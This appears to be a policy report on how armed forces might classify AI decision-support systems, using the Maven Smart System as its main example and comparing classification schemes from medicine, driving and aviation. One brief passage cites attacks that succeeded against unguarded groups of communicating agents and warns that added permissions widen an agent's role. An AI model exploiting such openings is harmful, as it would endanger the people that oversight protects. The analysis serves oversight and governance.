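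Operators can also trust a system too little. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had, according to Kahn and colleagues, correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under stress. Recording only cases of too much trust would therefore be misleading.

The evidence about Lavender is harder to assess because the basic facts are in dispute. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, summarises both sides. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army relied heavily on AI-generated target lists and approved names too quickly for the usual checks. The disputed figures include a list of 37,000 people, about 20 seconds for each approval and an error rate of 10 per cent.

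The Israeli military confirmed that Lavender existed but called the reported figures "baseless in fact". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that its systems aid human analysis without replacing it. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, Israeli procedures require a series of steps to confirm that a target is military and to limit harm to civilians, and only a commander may make the final decision to use force.

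These replies mostly concern the rules, while the officers' accounts concern what people did. Both could be true, since a reviewer can complete every required step in 20 seconds if the steps are easy to tick off. Six anonymous sources can show that something deserves investigation, but not how common it was, and having a formal procedure doesn't mean reviewers had time to follow it properly. Logs of how many cases each reviewer handled, and how long they spent on each, would settle much of the argument.

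Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted as sufficient for staff to act on a name from the software. If so, the cause was a decision by the organisation rather than a bias in its operators. That decision would still belong in the record, because a lower threshold sends reviewers more doubtful names.

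Even if the disputed figures are right, the length of the list didn't by itself force anyone to decide in 20 seconds. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 3,080 hours at five minutes each. Ten people working ten-hour days could complete the longer review in about a month. The names may have arrived in bursts, or commanders may have felt that they couldn't wait, but either would be a fact about the pace of the operation, not about the software.

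### Trust by proxy and the people in the middle

Reviewers also influence one another. Lushenko uses "trust by proxy" for trust that comes from watching how other people treat a machine. In an army, junior officers may copy their superiors instead of judging the system for themselves. Richard reports that panellists at the UN webinar raised this when discussing both too little trust and too much. A colonel's attitude could lead a whole staff to ignore a good system or accept a bad one.

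A second reviewer adds more protection if the two reviewers judge independently. Suppose each reviewer misses one error in five. Two independent reviewers will both miss only one error in 25, but if the second copies the first, they will still miss one in five, and the unit will have used twice the staff time without catching more errors. The Cove proposes a second reviewer for AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk. This would probably work better if the second reviewer had to decide before seeing the first one's decision.

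The Cove's proposals also show that a safeguard can need more time than the decision allows. In its opening scenario, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. It later proposes that the legal officer work through five questions, including whether the target is lawful based on evidence independent of the AI. That would leave six seconds for each question. The questions are good, but a unit would have to slow down to use them properly.

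Somebody has to notice such problems before the system is in use. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, give this job to "integrators", the project managers, engineers, lawyers and human-factors experts who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. They explain the users' work to the developers and show the users what the software can do. The paper covers systems that advise leaders on whether to go to war, but a targeting cell needs the same work. Integrators may decide what a reviewer sees on the screen, where an output goes next and how staff learn to question it.

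A technically sound system can fail because of how people use it. Müller and colleagues give the historical example of Japan's naval codes in the Second World War. Japanese forces reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers discover the plan to attack Midway. Müller and colleagues argue that better user training might have prevented this.

Integrators are often in a weak position to object. Their users may be generals or ministers, who can overrule integrators and dismiss those who are outside consultants. Müller and colleagues worry that this will keep integrators silent. Senior users are also few, which makes it hard to test different designs on them. An earlier version of the paper, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht's *Integrators at War* (2025), observes that people usually blame failures on "design faults" or "user error" and overlook how the organisation integrated the system.

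Müller and colleagues support this with historical examples and argument, but do not measure how much integrators improve results. Still, recording who the integrator is, whom they report to and whether they can delay a system's introduction would take little effort, and a blank entry would show the buyer that nobody has the job.

### A forecast at purchase and a measurement in use

A buyer might object that effects on the organisation don't belong in a classification of systems, because they arise only after a particular unit starts using one. Müller and colleagues give this objection some support, since they consider every integration unique. A procurement officer can't know, for example, how many reviewers a headquarters will have on a night shift three years later.

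It is true that organisational effects can't form part of a permanent label for a product. But buyers already have to make assumptions about them. Anyone who buys a target recommender has some idea of how many targets it will nominate and who will check them, even if nobody writes it down. The solution is to keep two entries, a forecast attached to the purchase and a dated measurement attached to each unit that uses the system. For a hypothetical cell, they might look like this:

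| Effect | Forecast at purchase | Measured after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations at the busiest time | 100 an hour | 1,000 an hour |
| Reviewers on shift | 10 | 10 |
| Time available for each | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Posts removed | None | 4 analysts |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught | 18 of 20, in a trial | 9 of 20 |
| Who can reject an output | Any reviewer | Any reviewer, but only the shift leader does |
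| Who investigates errors | A team outside the unit | The unit's own commander |

The forecast was badly wrong but still useful. The buyer could have written it into the contract by requiring software that logs the time of each decision and lets the unit cap the number of nominations. The unit could also compare its own figure with the forecast, without which 36 seconds might have come to seem normal.

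Both the seller and the officials who want the purchase have reasons to make optimistic forecasts. A trial with realistic numbers of staff and nominations would help, though participants may behave differently because they know they are being watched. The buyer should also keep the original forecast after the measurements arrive, so that later buyers can find out if, for example, a supplier's last three systems each produced ten times the expected workload.

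Some conditions, such as the tempo of targeting, are easier to predict than how many seconds each case will get. An article in The Cove suggests a matrix for setting standards of conduct that combines five phases of targeting, three tempos (deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive) and three roles for the AI, ranging from decision support to recommending an action and executing it. The article leaves the armed forces to fill in the 45 combinations. A buyer who expects time-sensitive use can require a faster display or a lower cap on nominations without knowing the exact workload.

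Measurements have problems too. If a unit sets a minimum of two minutes per case, reviewers can leave a case open while they do something else. A commander may not want to report figures that make the unit look careless. Outsiders are also unlikely to see the figures, because an enemy could use them to try to flood the reviewers with false targets. Having an inspector from outside the unit run the planted-error tests would reduce the first two problems, but few commanders would welcome an inspector during a war.

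A measurement also goes out of date. The Cove recommends that its government decide when a new version of a model should trigger a fresh legal review of a decision support system already in use. It would make sense to measure organisational effects again at the same point, and also after a large cut in staff or a jump in the number of nominations. The software may not have changed in the last two cases, so a rule based only on software updates would miss them.

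Organisational effects can determine what a unit may do with a system, but a buyer can't use them to identify what kind of system is on offer, because the two units at the start of this section have the same one. For example, a force could allow a unit to use a target recommender only while reviewers have at least five minutes for each case and catch at least nine in ten planted errors. A unit that fell below either limit would have to reduce nominations or find more reviewers before approving another strike. Somebody outside the unit would need the power to enforce this, because otherwise the commander who wants the strikes would also have to stop them.

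## Whether one system can have one class

If two units with the same software can need different limits, it isn't obvious what a class should apply to. It could apply to the product, meaning whatever the supplier sells under one name. It could apply to a configured deployment, meaning one version running in one headquarters with its own data, settings and permissions. Or it could apply to a single use, such as one officer asking for a list of missile launchers near a port.

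Procurement officials tend to classify by product, because they sign contracts for products and a supplier can answer only for what it sold. Testers need to classify by deployment, which is why the Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum ties each safety review to a given configuration and use. Wood and colleagues' emphasis on context supports classifying by use. The choice hardly matters for a maintenance forecaster like PANDA, which does one job, but it matters a great deal for a platform that does dozens.

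### What the Maven Smart System does

The best test of whether one system can have one class is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, the 2017 effort to find objects in drone video, and people still use "Maven" for both. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives a detailed account. The system puts data from many sources on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using 179 in 2024. Computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user works in a single program to pick a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result.

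Much of Maven's work has little to do with strikes. Marines now file situation reports through a Maven application, and an October licence opened the platform to every Marine command, including the reserves (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). The Pentagon is adding data on logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgets. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). Another Pentagon official said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

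Officials have confirmed only part of what Maven did in the 2026 war with Iran. Stanley said it helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Defense officials also credit it with helping to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that humans make the final decisions about what to shoot, but DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not name any AI system. The claim that Anthropic's Claude models supported the campaign through Maven comes from press reports. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well Maven had performed.

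The official totals work out at about 21 targets an hour over the first four days and 14 an hour over the 38 days. Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) attributes a much larger figure, 1,000 an hour, to Central Command as the rate at which it was generating targets. But *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) had already described army leaders' hope that firing units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. The larger figure seems to be this goal, since repeated as a measurement.

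The rate of fourteen strikes an hour also doesn't give the reviewers' workload, because it excludes rejected nominations and the Pentagon hasn't said how many reviewers shared the work. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says operators have very little time to review each target, but he gives no figure.

Maven's part in the bombing of the school in Minab is also unclear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a preliminary Central Command assessment. According to this account, American maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school, and the building went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The Pentagon had not released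 its findings as of late November. If the preliminary account is right, the facts worth recording are the age of the map data and who checked the list, which are not properties of the product.

### Four answers for one platform

Maven's workflow roles include every step of an attack, as well as logistics and administration. Klare reports that Maven can also turn damage assessments into new target lists within minutes, so its output at the "assess" step becomes its input at "find".

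Weapon autonomy gives a simpler answer, though a disputed one. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite Maven as an example of decision support, so they don't count it as a weapon system. The wider definition in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* might include it. The Lieber Institute article argues that Maven's role has expanded to cover the whole targeting cycle, and that the distinction between assisting people and deciding for them has blurred. That may be true, but only the settings and habits of a particular headquarters would show how much its officers have delegated.

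Maven would score high on the four-function scale of delegation for gathering and analysing information, and low for ordering a strike. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed also describe a Maven tool that handles requests to share intelligence with allies, including "auto-disseminating releasable products to partner networks". If no officer approves each release, Maven has more authority to share intelligence with allies than to order a strike.

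No single answer describes the organisational effects of the whole product, because they differ between uses. Enabling a targeting cell of 20 people to match a cell of 2,000 is a very different change from reducing the time a battalion spends on paperwork.

| View | Proposing targets | Sharing intelligence with allies | Summarising a battalion's readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow role | Several steps of an attack | Information management | Personnel and logistics |
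| Weapon autonomy | Disputed | Not a weapon | Not a weapon |
| Delegated authority | High for analysis, low for the strike | Possibly high throughout | High for the arithmetic, low for deployment |
| Organisational effects | Far fewer staff; time per target unpublished | Probably shorter waits for approval | Less manual paperwork |

The use of Maven that deserves most attention also depends on how the system is classified. Under workflow role, it is proposing targets, because a mistake there can kill people. Under delegated authority, it may be sharing intelligence, because a mistake there could reach an ally before anyone notices it. A single label for Maven could reflect only one of these answers.

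### A record for two uses

The readiness summary is a real use. DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools* describes how Warrant Officer Charles Davis, the chief maintenance officer of an American intelligence battalion, discovered Maven and started making tools in it because "no one told me I couldn't". The tools combine records of people, equipment and property into a live picture of the battalion's readiness. The battalion's division must be able to deploy anywhere in the world within 18 hours.

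The table compares this use with target nomination. The first three rows are based on public descriptions of Maven. The other entries are hypothetical, because the Pentagon doesn't publish those details.

| Field | Target nomination in a regional headquarters | Readiness summary in an intelligence battalion |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Possible targets, with ranked options for striking each | Live totals of people, equipment and property |
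| Workflow step | Find, fix and target | Personnel and logistics |
| Next user | An analyst, then the officer who approves strikes | The battalion commander and staff |
| Delegated authority | Software filters and ranks; an officer approves each target and orders each strike | Software updates the totals unasked; the commander decides what to do about them |
| Default if nobody responds | The nomination lapses after 30 minutes | The summary stays up, with a warning after 24 hours without a check |
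| Stop power | Any analyst can reject a target; the watch officer can turn nominations off | The maintenance chief can withdraw the tool; the army's information office can block it |
| Model version | Vision model 4.2; language model B, November release | Language model B, November release |
| Reviewer load | 20 nominations an hour for 4 analysts, or 12 minutes each | One daily check of 10 vehicles against the totals |
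| Date of review | 1 December 2026; next by 1 March 2027 | 1 December 2026; next by 1 December 2027 |

These two uses share a platform and a language model but have little else in common. An error in the readiness summary could lead a commander to promise vehicles that don't run, but a mechanic would probably notice before the unit left. If the system picks a wrong target, an analyst and one officer may be the only people who could catch the error before a missile is launched.

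Reviewers should look at results as well as settings. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. For target nomination, reviewers who confirmed the software version but ignored what the strikes had hit would miss most of what a commander needs to know.

The readiness record may already need a new entry because the next user has changed, even if the software hasn't. Officials say that the battalion's tools have begun to reach the brigade above it. A battalion commander who sees a strange total can ask the maintenance chief about it, but a brigade commander comparing several battalions might mistake a missing record for a broken vehicle.

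### New tasks, new permissions and new models

A conventional program does the jobs its developers built it for, so a new job usually means a new version that somebody can test. A user can give a language model a new job by typing a request. Maven's Threads tool lets people upload documents and analyse them however they like. Another tool, Logic, lets users who can't write code build functions that run on a language model. An officer could use Threads to analyse a repair manual and, an hour later, intelligence about a possible target. A record made for the first task would be badly wrong for the second.

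This already causes some trouble. Leonel Garciga, the US Army's chief information officer, told DefenseScoop that people sometimes try intelligence work on a platform that isn't ready for it, and that technical limits usually catch them. The army also took another soldier-made tool, VECTOR, offline for a compliance review after it was advertised as able to pull historical promotion data. Formal approval is far too slow to keep up with new uses. Stanley said getting from a Pentagon announcement to permission to run software on its networks could take 18 months, while a soldier can put approved software to a new use in an afternoon.

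An AI agent's role depends partly on its permissions. An agent that can only read a target list is a research assistant, but it becomes part of the targeting process if an administrator lets it edit the list, even though the model and interface are the same. Braga and colleagues warn that every new database or tool also gives attackers another way in. They cite tests in which attacks on groups of communicating agents without adequate safeguards succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time. Agents also become less reliable as tasks grow longer, so a test on a five-step task is weak evidence of how they will perform on a fifty-step one.

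The model inside a system can also change. In March 2026, a Marine colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would use Maven without Claude (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Press reports described Claude as supporting the Iran campaign through Maven that same month. By late September the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic with OpenAI in the system, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). Officers who had learned what one model tended to leave out of a summary would have had to learn this again for the next model, even though the product name was the same.

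Maven changed often as it was developed. The army corps that shaped it worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and release, and at least 21 companies took part, some of which later left. Probasco also reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that developers then improved it. The algorithm's version hadn't changed with the weather, so nobody could have detected the decline from the version number alone.

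A new model can also change the workload. CSIS cites one anonymous official's estimate that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If nominations rose in proportion, turning on a language model would increase each reviewer's workload fivefold, as much as removing four-fifths of the reviewers would.

### The Space Force's three tiers

The US Space Force has tried to bring some order to this with three tiers, which Edwards (2026), in *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*, reported in March. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* explains them:

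- Enterprise AI is for everyone, like a word processor. The example is the Pentagon's general AI platform, which gives staff access to commercial language models.
- Functional AI serves a profession. An acquisition tool, for instance, might be a general model with extra training on procurement regulations.
- Mission-specific AI solves one problem for one operational unit, such as telling a missile-warning crew what type of missile it is tracking.

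The tiers are easy to understand and help with some buying decisions. It makes sense to buy an enterprise tool once for the whole force and to involve the missile-warning crew in designing its own tool. The tiers also separate a general model from the specialised products that companies build on it.

The three tiers are a much weaker guide to risk, because they sort tools by how many kinds of people the tools serve. The Space Force's examples of functions include both acquisition and operations, so a contract-drafting assistant and a tool for planning an attack could both be functional AI. An officer who asks an enterprise chatbot to rank targets is still using enterprise AI. Maven fits all three tiers, since it has general language tools, functions for intelligence staff, and applications that individual units have built for their own use.

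The tiers also depend on one another because functional tools often start from an enterprise model, so replacing that model could change many tools a tier up. Bartley Stewart, the command's data and AI officer, sees great potential in using AI to make other tools, including the algorithms that do a job. An enterprise model could write software for a missile-warning unit without being the system the unit runs. The tier would be a useful extra field in a record if the record also lists the underlying model.

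### Classifying by intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A system is high-risk if that purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, or if the system is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside safety assessment. The Act doesn't apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but armed forces can still borrow its method.

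General-purpose systems are hard to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote those uses. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't lower the class either, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The Act makes human oversight a requirement for high-risk systems.

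Armed forces could learn from that last point, because a supplier can't escape the strict class by adding an approval button, regardless of how quickly people press it. But the rule would be too broad for Maven. Palantir lists target management among the platform's basic capabilities, so the whole platform would go in the strict class, including the battalion's readiness summary. The rule also starts from what the provider intends, and no supplier intended Davis's particular tools.

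The Act partly addresses this. A customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's duties. An armed force could adapt this rule and require a unit to file a new record whenever it puts a platform to a new use. A warrant officer couldn't do all the testing that the Act requires of a provider, so the unit would need a technical office to do it. Nobody yet knows how well the European rule works, because the guidelines are still a draft and the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027.

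### The cost of many records

Staff cannot classify every use separately. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense (*'Insatiable appetite' for AI*) that Maven's usage during the Iran campaign reached about 20 billion tokens in a day. A token is a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. At 500 tokens for a question and answer, that is 40 million exchanges. Agents can use far more tokens on one task, so the number of tasks was probably much lower, but still too high to classify one by one. Software can log individual uses, and investigators can read the logs after a mistake.

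A more practical unit to classify is a recurring use within a configured deployment, such as nominating targets in one headquarters. There would still be many such uses, and more will come. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied how similar software could help resupply artillery with ammunition and plan daily air sorties, and it expects new risks in both.

Suppose a force has 2,000 recurring uses of one platform, of which 100 could lead to an attack. A short record takes two hours and a full review takes 40. Recording every use and fully reviewing those 100 would take 4,000 + 4,000 = 8,000 hours. Under one strict label for the whole platform, the force would fully review all 2,000 uses, which would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 people working for a year. One lenient label would take almost no time but would leave all 100 uses that could lead to an attack without a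 full review.

The numbers are invented, but the comparison isn't very sensitive to them. With these review times, use-level records take less time overall than the strict label until 95 per cent of uses need the full review. The bigger worry is that people will fill in the forms badly. A unit that wants its tool quickly has a reason to describe it as harmless, and if units did this for 10 of the 100 dangerous uses, those 10 would not get the full review. The strict label would require a full review for them too, but reviewers with 2,000 files to get through might not read any of them very closely.

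Much of the form-filling is avoidable. The buyer could complete one entry for the product, covering the supplier, the contract and the available models. Each headquarters could add its settings, data and permissions once. Each use record would then need only the fields that differ, and battalions with identical readiness summaries could share one record. If testers found a fault in a vision model, the product entry would help them find every use that depended on it.

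So an inventory can list Maven as one entry, but giving the whole system one class doesn't make sense. The class that determines which checks apply should be assigned to each recurring use in a stated configuration.

### When to classify again

A force could reopen a record when any of these things happens:

- **The output goes to someone new, or they use it for something new.** The US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*. A tool for analysts needs a different record once its output can start a boarding.
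- **The system gains a permission.** Examples are editing a target list, sending a message outside the headquarters or calling another agent.
- **Somebody replaces or retrains the model.** Testers could rerun a fixed set of cases and reopen the record if the rankings, errors or refusals change by more than an agreed amount.
- **The data or the setting changes.** This includes a new source, an old source that nobody has updated, and a move to a different climate or enemy.
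- **The default changes.** A proposal that used to lapse without an answer might now go ahead.
- **The workload passes a limit.** If the record assumes 12 minutes for each case, falling below six could be the trigger.

Repairing the login page shouldn't reopen a classification record, and neither should adding users, unless they bring new uses or overload the reviewers. A new screen layout might justify reopening one if it changes how people read a recommendation. If every small update reopened every record, staff would soon approve the new records without reading them.

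Software can detect a new version, permission or data source and alert the record's owner. It is much worse at noticing that a colonel has started using a readiness summary to choose which battalion to send. The force has to rely on the people who receive the output to notice such changes, so they need to know which uses the record allows.

The force also has to decide what happens while it reclassifies a use. If the use could lead to an attack, the new permission or model should stay off until someone outside the unit approves it. A named commander could sign an emergency exception, which should expire within days. A readiness summary could continue while its owner updates the form. Both records should lapse on a fixed date, in case nobody notices a change that requires reclassification. Ninety days would suit target nomination if Maven's developers still work to their old cycle, and a year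 is probably enough for the battalion's vehicles.

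## How medicine, aviation and road transport built their classifications

Other organisations needed a rule for when to reclassify software before armed forces did. Under international guidance dating from 2014, manufacturers of medical software should reconsider a product's category if they change its stated purpose. People working in road transport and aviation have also had years to find out where their classifications fail.

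### Medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, wrote its scheme because older rules suited hardware. Those rules considered whether a device enters the body, transmits energy to it or sits close to a sensitive organ. These criteria are of little use for classifying a phone app that analyses a scan. Software also spreads in many copies outside its maker's control, and users often have to install updates themselves. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that has a medical purpose of its own without being part of a hardware device, such as an app that diagnoses skin lesions. It doesn't cover the program that drives an infusion pump.

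The scheme crosses two properties. One is the seriousness of the patient's condition:

- Critical: accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration.
- Serious: the disease is moderate in progression and often curable, and the user normally has time to notice a wrong recommendation.
- Non-serious: the disease progresses slowly and predictably, and needs only minor treatment.

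The other property is what people or devices do with the output. Software informs care if its output won't trigger action immediately or soon. It drives care if the output guides the next test or treatment, which includes triage. It treats or diagnoses if a person or another device will act on the output immediately or soon.

| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
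| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact on patients and category I the lowest.

Suppose a program analyses brain scans from people who have just had a stroke. Doctors need to know quickly whether a clot or a bleed caused the stroke, because they may give a clot-dissolving drug only if it was a clot. The condition is critical and doctors choose the treatment based on the program's answer, so the program goes in category IV. If it only moved urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue, that would be triage, and it would drop to category III. If it only assembled the patient's old scans for background reading, it would be in category II.

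The definitions also take some account of whether anyone can catch a mistake. IMDRF notes that urgency can reduce a user's ability to reflect on an output, and it treats a serious condition as critical if lay people will use the software without specialist support. For example, IMDRF puts an app that listens for interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper in category III. Under the lay-user rule, the app would move to category IV if people used it without a specialist's help.

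A product used for several conditions takes the highest category that applies to any of them. A program that is one module of a larger system keeps its own category. The second rule would suit a platform like Maven, whose modules do very different jobs.

The category alone imposes no duties. IMDRF left controls to each country's law and said that the framework needed more work before regulators used it to set controls. The US FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* presents the framework as a way for manufacturers and regulators to identify risk categories more clearly. Leaving controls to national law probably made agreement possible, since a regulator could accept the vocabulary without changing its approval process.

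The grid seems harder to apply than it looks, even in IMDRF's own examples. For software that predicts a person's risk of stroke or heart disease, IMDRF cites the rule for informing care in a critical condition. But it then describes finding early signs of a condition that isn't time-critical, which fits the rule for driving care in a serious condition. Both rules lead to category II, so the mistake doesn't affect the result here, but a manufacturer who copied the reasoning for another product could choose the wrong category.

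The larger problem is that a classification based on two properties leaves out a lot. IMDRF knew in 2014 that a program's transparency and the platform it runs on affect safety, but neither influences the category. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) covers much of what was left out. It applies to all software that counts as a medical device, including software inside hardware, and describes each product under four headings: the medical problem, the context of use, the software's function, and how the software will change.

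Several entries resemble the facets that a military record would need. The guidance describes when an output arrives, from early (such as triage) to late (such as a recommended dose), and which other steps depend on it. It gives four degrees of autonomy: a user weighs the output before deciding, the output takes effect while a user supervises, the software acts alone in certain cases, or it acts alone in all cases. The example of the third is a program that clears normal results itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. The clinician reviews every result flagged as abnormal but never sees a disease that the program missed.

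The entries on change cover who controls updates (the manufacturer, the user or the software itself) and whether an update reaches one patient, one clinic or a whole country. IMDRF also treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their contexts of use differ, which supports classifying a military system by its use.

Two pieces of IMDRF's advice on risk seem especially useful. Because there is no broad agreement on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, IMDRF suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating the chance of harm from the other factors. It also advises manufacturers to categorise the risk before counting any safeguards. A military buyer who followed this advice would classify a target recommender as if its errors were certain to occur, and only then consider how many of them reviewers might catch.

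EFPIA (2024), the European pharmaceutical industry's federation, warned that some readers mistook the draft of the new guidance for a replacement of the 2014 grid, and suggested a sentence to correct this. The final version includes that sentence almost word for word. It also adds a reminder to revisit the risk description as software changes, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists.

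Medicine has therefore kept a coarse grid for sorting and added a detailed description beside it. This approach is flexible. IMDRF doesn't want manufacturers to treat the 2025 guidance as a checklist, and it prescribes no single correct category for any device. The drawback is that two regulators could agree on every fact about a product and still put it in different risk classes.

### Driving automation

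Engineers and regulators began with several competing scales for automated cars. Germany's highway research institute published one in 2012, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published another in 2013. SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued its own in January 2014 as standard J3016. NHTSA replaced its scale with the SAE levels in 2016. SAE has revised the standard three times, most recently in 2021 with the international standards organisation ISO.

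The levels describe how a person and a car share the task of driving. SAE distinguishes between steering and speed control, watching the road and responding to it, and taking over when something goes wrong. It uses "operational design domain" to mean the conditions in which a feature is meant to work, such as motorways in dry weather.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who monitors the road | Who takes over if the system can't cope |
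|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking | Driver | Driver |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one; driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2: partial automation | System does both | Driver | Driver |
| 3: conditional automation | System, in set conditions | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4: high automation | System, in set conditions | System | System |
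| 5: full automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The driver's job changes most between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the car may steer itself, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver may stop watching but must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, nobody has to take over, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

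The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and at level 2 on the next street. It also reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. SAE states that the levels don't rank features by merit or sophistication. A level 4 shuttle that never leaves a car park may be much simpler than a level 2 car that can steer itself on most roads.

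People often misunderstand what they must do while using a level 2 system. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers that covered five level 2 systems. Respondents knew the systems' names but not which carmakers sold them. When the name was "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names.

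IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of such systems in 2022. Among people who used General Motors' Super Cruise, 53 per cent said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, which may partly explain its higher figure. Both surveys measured beliefs, not crashes, and they show more about product names than about SAE's numbers, which many drivers have probably never seen. That is also a problem for the classification, because a correct class in a technical document does little to help a driver who knows only the brand name.

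Marketing has made the SAE levels more confusing. Tesla sold a Level 2 feature as "Full Self-Driving" for years before it added the word "Supervised" in 2024. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of its driver assistance was deceptive. Suppliers also advertise "Level 2+", which isn't an SAE level.

The standard imposes no duties, but governments have attached duties to its levels. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving systems at level 2 and above. California requires permits for testing vehicles at levels 3 to 5, and Tesla told the state that its city-driving feature was at level 2. A carmaker can therefore have a legal reason to classify a feature at a lower level, even when it has a commercial reason to make the feature sound more autonomous. Because the level depends on design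 intent, the carmaker also assigns it. Sellers of military systems could be in the same position.

A military record could avoid some of this by stating the operator's duty in words. "The operator must watch the video throughout and can't rely on a warning" is harder to misread than "level 2". The number could still help people search an inventory, as long as nobody used it to tell an operator what to do.

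### European aviation levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how people and machines share authority. Aviation's methods for approving software assume that engineers can trace a program's behaviour back to written requirements, but a machine-learning system gets much of its behaviour from data. EASA therefore needed extra requirements for such systems and a way to decide how many to apply to each one.

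In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. The paper's AI levels build on the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues described, from acquiring information to carrying out an action.

| Level | What the AI does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports gathering and analysing information | Full | Predicting an aircraft's path |
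| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically while the user can check every decision and step in | Full | Configuring the aircraft for landing |
| 2B | Takes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the user can override it when an alert shows a safety need | Limited | A fleet of drones with one remote supervisor |
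| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | A flight that nobody supervises |

Applicants have to justify the level they choose, and should choose the higher one if in doubt. A system with several functions takes the highest level any of them reaches, and keeps it for the whole flight. This partly answers the Defense Science Board's complaint that the division of work changes during a mission, because EASA's level describes the most authority the system can have rather than how much it has at a given moment. But a co-pilot program that makes decisions only in an emergency gets the same level as one that makes them throughout a flight.

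EASA also warns applicants not to divide a system into very small functions, because one trivial automatic function could then raise the level of the whole system. This advice is sensible, but it gives applicants some room to choose the level through how they describe the task.

The line between levels 1B and 2A isn't quite clear either. Suppose a pilot chooses a course of action and the AI carries it out. EASA says in one place that users carry out all actions at level 1, and in another that a level 1 system may sometimes act automatically. It also places automatic execution of a user's decision at level 2A. The rule about doubtful cases would put this system at 2A, but two careful engineers who overlooked that rule could easily disagree.

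EASA uses both the AI level and how critical the system is to safety to decide which objectives an applicant has to meet for data, testing, explanations and human factors. For now, it won't accept machine learning in components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft equipment, even if the AI only advises the pilot. A military force could likewise record delegated authority and possible harm separately, and set its requirements from the combination.

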